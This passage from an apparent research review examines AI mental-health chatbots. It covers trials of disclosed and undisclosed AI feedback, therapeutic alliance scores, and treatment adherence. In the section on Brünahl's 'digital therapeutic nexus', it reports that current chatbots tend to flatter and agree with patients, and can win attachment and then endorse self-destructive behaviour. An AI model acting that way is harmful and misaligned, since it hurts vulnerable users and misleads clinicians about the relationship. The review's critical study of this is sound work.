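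The conspiracy experiment suggests that a label might matter more when the conversation is the entire intervention. The conversation worked by persuading people, so their view of the speaker could directly influence the result. In the Swedish programme, the conversation was a small addition to modules that worked without it. If this explanation is right, a label is more likely to change the results of a therapy chatbot that provides the whole treatment than those of AI comments on homework. Nobody has yet tested this with a crossed trial of a chatbot as the sole therapist, so the Swedish result should not reassure a clinic that plans to introduce such a chatbot.

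### Deceiving participants about the source

Hlynsson and colleagues defend the deception by arguing that the true effect of AI feedback cannot be isolated when every patient knows the source. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the procedure, participants agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them, and all of them could learn the truth at the end. Ethicists call such advance agreement "authorised deception". Huang and colleagues explained the deception to every participant afterwards, but do not report warning them in advance.

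Only about 20% of the Swedish participants asked who had written their feedback. The others may not have cared, or may have preferred not to spoil a good experience, and some of them may still credit a human therapist with comments that a model wrote. In the Hong Kong study, though, people who learned that their supposedly human counsellor was an AI lowered their ratings of the support they had received. It is not known whether such a discovery could also undo an improvement in symptoms.

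Telling patients that a human's messages come from an AI is a more serious lie than the reverse, because they may reveal things to the human reader that they would never knowingly tell a person. Patients who get AI feedback under a human name may feel cheated of a person's attention. Clients of the Chinese student counsellors could have revealed such things, since some of these clients said in interviews that they had worried less about privacy and stigma. Some participants in the 2014 experiment said they had opened up because no human was there to judge them.

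Deception is also harder to justify when a trial is too small to answer its question. The Swedish researchers misled roughly 87 patients and still could not tell whether the label matters. A larger trial could avoid false statements by telling some patients that either a therapist or an AI might write their feedback, and telling others which it is. Comparing AI feedback given without naming its source with AI feedback labelled as such would show how disclosure affects patients' response, but not how they respond when they are sure that a human is writing.

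## Trials of therapy openly delivered by AI, and the alliance patients report

A therapy chatbot has to provide the whole treatment, including whatever a relationship with a therapist would add, whereas the AI in the Swedish crossed trial only commented on homework. Several research groups have tested such chatbots with people who knew they were talking to a machine, and most also asked participants to rate the relationship. Those ratings are hard to interpret without knowing how alliance works with human therapists.

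### Alliance and outcome in human therapy

The usual questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory, which follows Bordin's definition. Its short revised version has 12 statements, and patients rate how often each is true from 1 to 5. Four statements concern goals, four concern tasks and four concern the bond. The goal statements cover, for example, whether patient and therapist agree on what the patient needs to work on, and the task statements cover whether the patient thinks the work in therapy will help her change. The bond statements include whether the therapist likes the patient and would still care about her if she did something the therapist disapproved of.

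Patients who report a better alliance tend to improve more. Flückiger and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 studies in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, calls this link moderate but robust. A correlation of this size accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome between patients. About 59 in 100 patients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average result, compared with 41 in 100 with a below-average alliance.

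Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation between alliance and outcome, 0.275, in 23 studies of internet-delivered therapy, the kind Maria's programme provides. The link evidently doesn't require patient and therapist to share a room, but those studies did not test whether it requires a human therapist.

Researchers dispute whether a good alliance causes improvement, follows it, or accompanies it in patients who are hopeful by temperament. If alliance only follows improvement, a chatbot's alliance scores, good or poor, would be no reason to expect similar results from treatment.

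Measuring alliance and symptoms at every session lets researchers see which changes first. Flückiger and colleagues pooled studies of this kind and found that alliance and symptoms each predicted the other during the early weeks of treatment. *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation* (Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, 2007) instead separated differences between therapists from differences between patients of the same therapist. Therapists who formed better alliances on average had patients who improved more, but among patients of the same therapist, those who reported a better alliance did not improve more.

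That result matters for chatbots because everyone who uses a particular chatbot has, in effect, the same therapist. If users with a better alliance improve more, the correlation comes entirely from differences between users and between their conversations, so it cannot show that a chatbot with higher alliance scores would be a better therapist. Researchers would have to compare several chatbots, or a chatbot and a human, to find that out.

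### Therabot: large improvements against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, since 2019. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the team wanted to combine proven techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that contribute to the results of psychotherapy, such as alliance and expectation.

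*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot in 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder (persistent, excessive worry) or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

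Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three conditions, after both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot's users with their own scores at the start, so they include natural recovery and regression to the mean, and overstate the chatbot's effect.

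Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial had no group receiving that therapy, so this comparison relies on other studies. A waiting list also gives patients no attention or reason to expect relief, so part of the benefit over it could be a placebo effect. Patients would still benefit, but less of their improvement would be due to Therabot's techniques.

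### Kai: better than group therapy that did not reduce anxiety

Kai is a commercial chatbot that sends daily check-ins and short exercises through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested it on 995 distressed university students in Israel (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). For 12 weeks, 336 students used Kai, 331 attended face-to-face group therapy and 328 stayed on a waiting list. Anxiety scores on a 21-point scale ended 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list.

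A companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports the averages behind the differences. It appears to analyse 977 students from the same trial. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, and the depression scale runs to 27.

| Group | Anxiety, start → 12 weeks | Depression, start → 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.64 → 6.72 |
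| Group therapy | 7.47 → 8.65 | 8.15 → 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 → 8.66 | 7.91 → 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 points in each of the other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from preventing the increase in anxiety that other students had during what the researchers describe as a period of prolonged national stress. That protection is valuable, but anxiety rose as much with group therapy as with no treatment, so Kai outperformed a human treatment that did not work for anxiety.

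The group therapy was also a weak comparison, because a psychologist led each 90-minute session for about 20 students, or about four and a half minutes per student. The comparison is fairer for depression, where the group therapy did help. Relative to the waiting list, it improved symptoms by 1.25 points and Kai improved them by 1.91. The 0.65-point difference was not significant at the researchers' corrected threshold, but its confidence interval (0.01 to 1.30 points in Kai's favour) makes it unlikely that Kai did worse. Neither treatment improved symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

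*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Anat Shoshani, who led the research, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. An assistant with no ties to the company assigned students to groups, and the analysts did not know which group was which. However, the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began. All outcomes were self-reported, and 36% of students did not respond at the three-month follow-up.

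### Two AI therapies for social anxiety

The Swedish group behind the crossed trial has also tested AI as the only source of personal support, again for social anxiety disorder, Maria's condition. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) assigned 102 adults with the disorder to one of two smartphone programmes or a waiting list, 34 per group. One programme used cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the hidden feelings and repeated relationship patterns behind a symptom. In both, an assistant running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet guided participants for four weeks, and a second AI component checked every reply against the treatment protocol. Participants knew they had an AI assistant but not which therapy it followed.

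On the same 68-point scale as in the crossed trial, participants improved by 9.64 points with the psychodynamic programme and 8.76 with the cognitive one. People on the waiting list improved by 6.63 points, and neither programme was significantly better than waiting at the end of treatment.

A month later, the psychodynamic group was 7.87 points less anxious than the waiting list, a significant difference, and the cognitive group was 6.22 points less anxious, which was not significant. This contrast is mostly due to chance differences in starting scores, because the psychodynamic group began 2.3 points less anxious than the waiting list and the cognitive group began level with it. After subtracting the starting differences, the advantage over waiting was 5.6 points for the psychodynamic programme and 6.2 for the cognitive one. Both estimates depend heavily on who answered, since 43 of the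 68 people with an AI assistant gave a follow-up score, compared with 31 of the 34 on the waiting list.

Of the people who answered a questionnaire about side effects, 76% reported at least one, usually the return of unpleasant memories. The crossed trial also found many side effects. These effects suggest that the assistants touched on difficult material, as therapy for social anxiety must.

### A therapy chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

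Comparisons with a waiting list can't separate the effects of a therapy's specific techniques from those of attention, hope and having somewhere to bring a problem. Kuta, Novak and colleagues came closer in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) by comparing ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT. Solution-focused therapy spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps the patient find a small next step. The ChatGPT group had to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. A third group only filled in questionnaires.

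The analysis covered 147 adults over three weeks. Compared with the questionnaire-only group, depression fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and well-being. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

The therapy protocol may have added nothing, and both groups may have benefited from talking and expecting to feel better. But ChatGPT is not a placebo, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about therapy and may well have offered similar advice. The researchers also designed the study to detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a useful difference between the groups. ChatMind's parent company also owns an app through which the researchers recruited some of the participants.

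### What the pooled trials add

Older evidence on therapy chatbots is less favourable for anxiety. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations more with a chatbot than in the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). For anxiety the difference was 0.03, and the confidence interval excludes a benefit larger than about 0.15. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was well above that limit, at roughly 0.43 standard deviations.

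The technology may explain part of the gap. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from prepared material and only two generated new text, so the pooled result mainly reflects an older generation of software. The control groups also differed. Several of the older trials gave theirs a self-help book, which is a harder test than a waiting list. Even so, generative chatbots do not reliably reduce anxiety. Therabot and Kai did, but the Swedish smartphone programmes and ChatMind had no significant effect on general anxiety.

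Research on chronic pain is at an earlier stage. Zamora-Tortosa and colleagues reviewed five chatbot trials with 572 participants, and four of the chatbots followed fixed rules. Pain was 0.77 standard deviations lower with a chatbot, a large effect, but the reviewers had little confidence in this result, partly because they judged three of the trials to be at high risk of bias. The control groups received usual care, a waiting-list place or nothing, so part of the difference could again be a placebo effect.

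Patients can report a good bond with an AI therapist that has not yet helped them much. In one of the five trials, people with the chatbot reported a better bond than the control group but no significant reduction in pain or in how much it limited their lives. In the Swedish smartphone trial, alliance scores were high from the first week, but symptoms at the end of treatment were not clearly better than on the waiting list.

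### What researchers compared the alliance scores with

The chatbot trials used different measures of the relationship and, more importantly, different points of comparison.

| System | Patients' rating of the relationship | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 3.59 out of 5 on the Working Alliance Inventory | Figures for outpatient psychotherapy |
| Kai | Warmth and competence similar to human therapists' | Therapists who led the groups in the same trial |
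| Swedish psychodynamic assistant | 22.3 out of 30 in week 1, 25.1 in week 4 | The cognitive assistant |
| Swedish cognitive assistant | 21.7 out of 30 in week 1, 24.2 in week 4 | The psychodynamic assistant |
| ChatMind | Not measured | None |

The claim that patients bond with Therabot as they do with human therapists therefore rests on comparing scores from different people in different studies. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), who worked for the company that made the chatbot Woebot, similarly compared its users' ratings with published figures for other forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. The review *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* puts the average for chatbots at about 3.36 out of 5 and describes this as a close match for human therapy.

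Such comparisons are weak because patients who choose a chatbot differ from patients who see a therapist. Therabot's users answered an online advertisement and were willing to try an AI. People repelled by the idea never joined, so they could not lower the average. A randomised trial that included some of these people would divide them about evenly between the human and the AI.

Drop-out makes the problem worse because dissatisfied users may leave before they rate the alliance. Suppose that 60 of a chatbot's 100 users would rate the alliance at 4.0 and the other 40 would rate it at 2.5, for an average of 3.4. If 30 of the less satisfied users leave before the questionnaire, the average rises to 3.8. These numbers are invented, but real studies lose many people. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed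 1,205 Wysa users within five days of installation and found an average alliance score of 3.64. Three days later the average had risen, but only 226 people had answered again.

Patients may also judge a machine by a different standard. Someone who expected a clumsy program may give a fluent one a 4, but might give a 3 to a therapist who seemed slightly distracted. A randomised trial wouldn't remove that difference, but it would let researchers check whether equal ratings go with equal improvement. "Comparable" also has no exact meaning unless researchers fix a margin in advance. Therabot's scores had a standard deviation of 1.27 on a scale four points wide, so its users differed greatly in how they rated the relationship.

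Kai's comparison is better because students were randomly assigned to the chatbot or a human. In HCPLive's interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani said that users rated Kai about as highly as the group therapists on warmth and competence. But students got personal replies from Kai and shared their psychologist with about 19 others, so the comparison doesn't show how Kai would do against a therapist who gave each student full attention.

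### Limbic's comparison with individual therapists

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a study of individual therapy in which 227 people had live text sessions with a licensed therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with additional software for clinical reasoning. The software was made by Limbic, a British company that sells AI for mental health care. Rollwage works at Limbic, so the company was testing its own product.

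According to Limbic's summary, 22 clinicians rated anonymous transcripts on a standard scale of competence in cognitive therapy, and they scored the sessions with Limbic's software higher than the therapists' sessions. The participants' ratings of the AI and the therapists did not differ significantly. The extra skill the clinicians saw may be one that only experts recognise, or one that benefits patients only after a single session has ended.

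Limbic describes the study as double-blind, which implies that participants did not know whether their therapist was a human or an AI. The study therefore does not measure alliance with an openly artificial therapist, or how knowing that the therapist is an AI affects it. The non-significant difference also does not prove that the ratings were equal.

None of these trials randomly assigned patients to either an individual human therapist or a chatbot they knew was a chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from the crossed trial, which found no significant difference in alliance, and from Huang and colleagues' study, in which chatbot users felt they had benefited much less than the student counsellors' clients did. A randomised comparison can therefore reveal a large difference in how people rate their treatment where a comparison with published averages might have found none.

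### Who is behind the chatbot

In these trials of therapy openly delivered by AI, clinicians usually provided backup. Staff stepped in 15 times when Therabot users raised safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Licensed clinicians reviewed Kai conversations that the software had flagged, and Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a human support team on call around the clock. In the Swedish smartphone trial, a psychologist was available to review any reply that a participant marked as inappropriate, but nobody marked one.

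Human support protects patients, and it may also affect how much they trust the chatbot. A student who gets a chatbot from her university, with psychologists on call, has a reason to trust it that someone who downloads an unknown app lacks. Her alliance rating might partly reflect trust in the psychologists. The trials can't show how much, because none of them varied what participants were told about the human supervision. Researchers could test this easily and without deception by describing the supervision prominently to one group and mentioning it to the other only in the consent form.

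### Does alliance drive improvement when the therapist is an AI?

In the Kai trial, students who reported a stronger alliance used the chatbot more and improved more. The standardised link between alliance and symptoms was −0.58 in the researchers' statistical model, where a negative number means that a stronger alliance went with fewer symptoms. This figure can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.278 in human therapy, because the two come from different kinds of analysis. The students rated both the alliance and their own symptoms, so a good mood while answering would have improved both ratings. They also all used the same chatbot, so the link has the weakness that Baldwin, Wampold and Imel identified among patients of a single therapist.

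The evidence from the Swedish smartphone trial is less conclusive. Participants with a better alliance in week 4 tended to finish with less anxiety, but the link was not significant (p = 0.09). The analysis included only 38 people, so it could reliably detect only a very strong link. Week 4 was also the last week of treatment, so some participants may have rated the alliance highly because they were already improving.

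Lonelier users may gain more from the relationship. In the companion paper, Shoshani and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison students, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among the loneliest users and by 1.1 points among the least lonely. Lonely students also wrote about twice as much to Kai. A chatbot might help these students by giving them company, in which case a relationship that a clinician would find shallow could still matter a good deal to them. But lonely students in group therapy also had better anxiety results than less lonely ones, so the pattern may not be specific to AI.

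### Whether the questionnaires still measure an alliance

Researchers call the relationship between a person and a program that provides therapy the "digital therapeutic alliance". They have mostly measured it by adapting older questionnaires. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory, for example, has six items, two each for goals, tasks and bond. The mobile version of the Agnew Relationship Measure has 25 items and also covers how openly users feel they can speak.

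Researchers can adapt a questionnaire simply by replacing "my therapist" with the name of an app, but this may change what the answers mean. A patient who trusts a chatbot and finds its advice excellent might still give the lowest score to the statement that the therapist likes her, because she believes that software cannot like anyone. Another patient might score it highly because the chatbot sounds fond of her. Their answers would differ because of their views about machines, even if the treatment had gone equally well for both.

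*From Alliance to Nexus* (Brünahl, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond wording, because current chatbots tend to agree with patients and flatter them. A patient who always gets agreement may report a warm bond and shared goals when the chatbot has only reflected her own goals back to her. Brünahl regards agreement as genuine only if disagreement was possible. In human therapy, the therapist sometimes questions a belief and the patient objects, which harms the relationship until they repair it. Brünahl cites research showing that patients can benefit greatly from such a repair.

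Brünahl therefore proposes to replace "digital therapeutic alliance" with "digital therapeutic nexus", a word for a connection between things of different natures, and to distinguish three levels:

- At the informational level, the system answers questions and gives instructions, like a search engine.
- At the supportive level, it responds to feelings and asks follow-up questions but avoids confrontation. Brünahl considers this the most dangerous level, because a flattering system can win a person's attachment and then endorse self-destructive behaviour.
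- At the transformational level, it remembers the patient's history, challenges her when that would help and repairs the relationship afterwards.

On this view, researchers should use alliance questionnaires only at the transformational level, which Brünahl says no current system has reached. Most of the scores in this section would then be uninterpretable as measures of alliance.

Some figures suggest that chatbots do best on bond, which warmth can produce, and worse on goals and tasks, which require working something out together. Wysa's users rated it 3.98 for bond but 3.64 overall, so if the three parts of the questionnaire count equally, goals and tasks averaged only about 3.5. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* reports the same pattern, with averages of 3.80 for bond and about 3.1 for goals and tasks. Patients of human therapists may also rate the bond highest, though,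 and in that case the pattern would not count against chatbots in particular.

The opposing, practical view is that the questionnaire is useful if people's answers predict who keeps using a chatbot and who improves, whether or not the machine feels anything. Shoshani calls the relationship with Kai functionally similar to an alliance and adds that Kai is neither a therapist nor a human attachment. Xu's study provides some support from the users' side. Of 26 people who used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, 18 described at least a tentative bond with one of the chatbots. Some liked to lead the conversation and others to follow, which resembles Bordin's idea that the bond depends on how well a therapy fits the person.

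Brünahl's standard would also exclude some human care. Maria's therapist, who only comments on homework, may never have reason to confront her. Yet alliance predicts outcome in internet-delivered therapy about as well as it does face to face, so a full cycle of conflict and repair does not seem necessary for the questionnaire to be informative. Brünahl also requires a system at the highest level to work without human supervision, but a clinician reading the messages seems unlikely to make a patient's agreement less genuine.

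Researchers could test part of this dispute by checking the alliance questionnaire for "measurement invariance", which means that it works the same way in different groups, so that equal scores indicate equal amounts of what it measures. The six-item questionnaire in the Swedish smartphone trial has passed this test across successive sessions of human therapy. A fair comparison of human and AI therapists would require it to pass between their two groups of patients. If patients who gave the same scores on the other items consistently scored AI lower on the statement about being liked, researchers could drop that item or adjust for it. The test would not show whether agreement with a flattering chatbot is real agreement. For that, researchers would need to count how often the chatbot disagreed with patients in their conversations.

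### Feeling unjudged

Some of what people value in AI therapy may not be alliance. Jacobson thinks Therabot's users felt comfortable because a bot "won't judge" them. In the Kai trial, 92.4% of users described their conversations as supportive and non-judgemental, and Xu's participants valued the same quality. One person in the Swedish smartphone trial found it easier to be herself with the AI than with people, because with the AI she did not adjust what she said to suit another person.

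People's greater willingness to disclose to a program, which Gratch and colleagues also found in their randomised experiment, is distinct from a bond. A patient can feel no connection with a program and still tell it something she has never told anyone. The Working Alliance Inventory would miss most of this benefit. A patient who rated the bond low but told her chatbot the truth about her fears would get a score indicating a weak relationship, even if that honesty was why the therapy was working.

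The same comfort could be a drawback for Maria, because people with social anxiety disorder recover partly by facing scrutiny and finding that they can bear it. Talking to a therapist is a mild form of scrutiny. A chatbot that spares her this might help her begin treatment but also let her avoid what she most needs to practise. Dolan reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. Some may have felt well enough to do without it, and others may have lost the motivation to try something harder.

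## Trials that measure whether patients follow the treatment

Patients may say they would try a harder treatment and never start it, and patients who rate a chatbot highly may still skip the exercises it sets. Research on human clinicians gives a rough idea of how much adherence depends on trust, and so of how much it might fall if patients trust an AI less.

### Trust, communication and adherence in human care

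Zolnierek and DiMatteo (2009), in *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment*, pooled research published between 1949 and August 2008. In 106 correlational studies, patients whose doctors communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not adhering than patients whose doctors communicated well. In another 21 studies, researchers trained doctors in communication, and the trained doctors' patients had 1.62 times the odds of adhering. If half of patients adhere without this training, roughly WHO's figure for adherence to long-term treatment, training would raise the share to about 62%.

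The experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations, because doctors may communicate better with patients who already follow their advice. Newer trials are less encouraging. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2014 onwards. In eight surveys that measured both at the same time, the pooled correlation between communication and adherence was 0.35. Six randomised trials with 733 patients found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93. Much of that average comes from one Turkish trial, in which nurses counselled 80 cancer patients. Four trials of pharmacists found a benefit of only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

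Patients leaving hospital seem to benefit more. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* pooled 15 trials with 4,033 patients. Patients were 24% more likely to be following their treatment after 30 days if staff had taken extra care to explain it. But nine of the trials had a high risk of bias, and a statistical test suggested that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

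Better communication gives patients information as well as a reason to trust, so these trials cannot show what trust contributes. Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, looked at trust itself, in 47 observational studies with 34,817 patients. The correlation with trust depended heavily on the outcome:

| Outcome | Correlation with trust |
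|---|---|
| Satisfaction with care | 0.57 |
| Health-related quality of life | 0.18 |
| Health behaviours that patients reported, such as taking medicines | 0.14 |
| Symptoms | 0.13 |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | −0.02 |

Trust therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in how well patients say they follow treatment, and only four studies reported measuring trust before the outcome. If the entire correlation of 0.14 were causal, and an AI label lowered trust by 0.27 standard deviations, as in the experiment by Reis and colleagues, adherence would fall by about 0.04 standard deviations, too little for most trials to detect. This estimate leaves out patients who refuse AI care altogether, since these studies did not include them.

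### Saying, using and doing

A patient can use an app, adhere to treatment or be willing to follow advice without doing the other two, but studies of AI tools often treat the three as much the same thing.

| What the patient does | How researchers measure it | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Says she would follow the advice | A rating scale after reading it | Agreeing costs nothing |
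| Uses the app | Automatic logs of opens, minutes and messages | Chatting is not necessarily treatment, and an app can be left open |
| Takes the drug | Questionnaires, pharmacy refills, pill counts, bottle caps that record each opening | Patients overstate, and a drug collected may stay in the cupboard |
| Practises what the therapy teaches | Completed exercise sheets or the patient's own account | A sheet shows that she wrote something, not what she did outside |
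| Attends a test or a vaccination | Clinic records | Few problems, though a visit can have other causes |

The label experiments measured almost only willingness. For Maria, the part of the therapy that helps is speaking up in a meeting. An app could record that she opened the exposure module, spent ten minutes in it and sent four messages, even if she had not said a word to her colleagues.

Self-reported adherence can bias comparisons between human and AI care. Keshtkar and colleagues found that 18 of their 24 studies relied on self-reports, and warn that nonadherent patients tend to be misclassified as adherent with this method. People want to look good in front of a clinician. If they are more candid with a chatbot, its patients will appear less adherent than a nurse's, even when both groups take the same number of pills. Refill or attendance records avoid this bias.

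### More use without better results

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested an app made by Limbic, a company with which several of them are affiliated. They recruited 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. They gave 322 of them the app, in which a chatbot led users through exercises. The other 218 got a digital workbook that presented the same course in text and pictures. The researchers encouraged everyone to use the materials four times a week but paid them only for completing weekly surveys. They left nine people in the workbook group out of the analysis because they had seen both versions.

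| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Times opened in the last week | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Fall in anxiety (scale of 0 to 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression (scale of 0 to 27) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

App users opened their materials 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on them, but their symptoms did not improve more. The average app user did about 40% of the 24 recommended sessions, and the average workbook user did 16%. The logs understate workbook use somewhat because 21 people printed their copy.

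The researchers originally planned to compare how much of the therapy people completed, but switched to minutes of use because their software could not track which workbook pages people had read. Talking through an exercise with a chatbot takes longer than reading about it, and the app also offered open-ended conversation, so the extra 45 minutes may have included little extra practice. The trial cannot show whether app users did more of the exercises.

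McFadyen and colleagues found that people who used either version for longer improved faster, and take this as a sign that the materials helped. But feeling better may also make it easier to continue, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many would have recovered anyway. Within the app group, anxiety fell more among people who chose more "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explored a problem and suggested an exercise. Because people chose these sessions themselves, a trial that assigns them at random would be needed to test whether they reduced anxiety.

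*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese trial with 1,187 adults, isolates the AI's contribution more clearly. It compared two versions of a six-week self-guided therapy for depression and a waiting list. In both versions, participants watched a weekly video and wrote down and questioned their negative thoughts. An animated character responded to what they wrote, giving sympathetic or practical comments based on the content in one version and making neutral noises such as "Uh-huh" in the other.

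The trial used older technology than its year of publication suggests. The program compared entries with 28,718 earlier ones and did not generate text as a chatbot does. The ethics approval number suggests that the study began around 2015. The researchers told participants only that they would use "the latest technology", so the trial tested automated feedback but not openly disclosed AI.

About half of the participants did an exercise in the first week. By the sixth week, participation had fallen to about 30% with the neutral character and just over 40% with the responsive one. In the researchers' model, the odds of taking part fell by about 25% a week without the AI feedback and about 8% a week with it. Of the people who received the feedback, 47.5% attended at least three of the six sessions, compared with 39.8% of those who did not.

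Here too, greater participation did not bring a greater benefit. After seven weeks, the average depression score, on a scale of 0 to 27, was 7.90 with AI feedback, 7.75 without it and 8.28 on the waiting list. None of the differences was significant. Eight more people in a hundred attending three sessions could hardly change the average when the therapy itself had so little effect. The same gain in attendance might matter in a therapy that worked better.

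So and colleagues also report that people who received sympathetic comments in the first week had ten times the odds of taking part later. That figure exaggerates the effect of sympathy because the character could only respond to people who had written something, so those who received comments had already shown that they would do the exercises.

### Knowing more and trusting less

At a hospital in Galway, Ireland, patients starting weekly injections of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, must first attend a teaching session with a nurse. Coleman, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *"Digital Clinicians" Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education*, assigned 27 patients to an animated "digital clinician" on a tablet and 16 to the nurse. The avatar followed a script that the team had checked against official drug information, showed films of the injection and quizzed patients during the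 session.

Patients taught by the avatar scored a median of 10 out of 12 on a knowledge test, compared with 8 for patients taught by the nurse. The avatar's patients trusted their teacher less. Asked to rate whether the teacher cared about them as a person, they gave a median of 6 out of 7, and the nurse's patients gave 7. Only 12 of the avatar's 27 patients were more than 90% satisfied, compared with 15 of the nurse's 16.

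Knowledge and trust moved in opposite directions, so the trial could have helped show which of them adherence depends on, but it did not record whether patients injected the drug. Two weeks later, patients in both groups reported similar confidence in injecting themselves, but the comparison covered only 15 people. The knowledge result is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers wrote the test themselves and quizzing may have prepared the avatar's patients for it.

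Every patient saw the nurse afterwards, as the trial's ethics required. A clinic that used the avatar this way would keep a human relationship while saving much of the nurse's teaching time. A larger trial could cheaply collect pharmacy records over the following months to show whether patients taught by the avatar continued their injections as long as those taught by the nurse.

### Does someone have to be waiting for the homework?

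People are more likely to finish internet-delivered therapy when a human guides them. Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, cite research in which people dropped out of unguided programmes about twice as often as guided ones. They add that guidance may improve effectiveness less than researchers once thought, and that in some recent trials it did not improve results, though it may still improve adherence.

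One explanation is that patients persist because a person expects them to. David Mohr and colleagues called this "supportive accountability" in 2011, and argued that it works when patients see the person as trustworthy, well-meaning and competent. On this account, Maria does her homework partly because her therapist will notice if she doesn't. An AI can also detect that she skipped it, but she may not mind disappointing an AI.

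Human guidance also brings reminders, deadlines, answers to questions and encouragement, but software can supply any of these. In the Japanese trial, sympathetic comments from a program slowed the decline in participation, so some of the benefit does not need a person. But that benefit was limited. Participants also received automatic reminders twice a week, and most of those who got the comments had still stopped by the sixth week.

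The Swedish crossed trial hints that who writes the feedback may not matter much for persistence. Patients were just as likely to give a final anxiety score after feedback written by an AI as after feedback written by a therapist, and somewhat less likely if they got no feedback. But giving a final score doesn't show that a patient completed the therapy, and half of the patients with AI feedback had been told that a human wrote it.

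Konijn and colleagues tested whether a physical presence could replace the human guide. In their first study, 39 students followed three short sessions on a website, with an on-screen avatar, or with a small talking robot. Students rated, from 1 to 6, how fully they had done the exercises between sessions. For the second exercise, a breathing technique, the average ratings were 5.08 with the robot, 3.08 with the avatar and 1.77 with the website. A stronger sense of connection with the robot seemed to explain the higher ratings in that group.

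However, the students with the robot had to go to a set place to meet it, while the others logged in from wherever they liked. People who make a journey may take the exercises more seriously. In the second study, all 22 students came to a laboratory, where they met either the robot or a picture of it on a laptop. The two groups no longer differed significantly in how much they practised between sessions, and students who felt a closer bond did not practise more. Students who met the robot completed all their sessions and the others completed 87%, but only because two people left after the first session.

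The change between the two studies fits the idea that keeping an appointment matters more than what happens during it, but it is weak evidence because there were so few participants. Both studies also used fixed scripts, and the students reported their own practice.

The surveys in Limbic's trial support the same conclusion. In the last week, 83% of people in each group filled in the questionnaire, although the app group opened its materials only once on average and the workbook group hardly at all. The researchers paid people to fill in the questionnaires, so accountability was not the only motive. Still, people who had largely abandoned the therapy could be reached, and they made time to respond when somebody asked for something specific.

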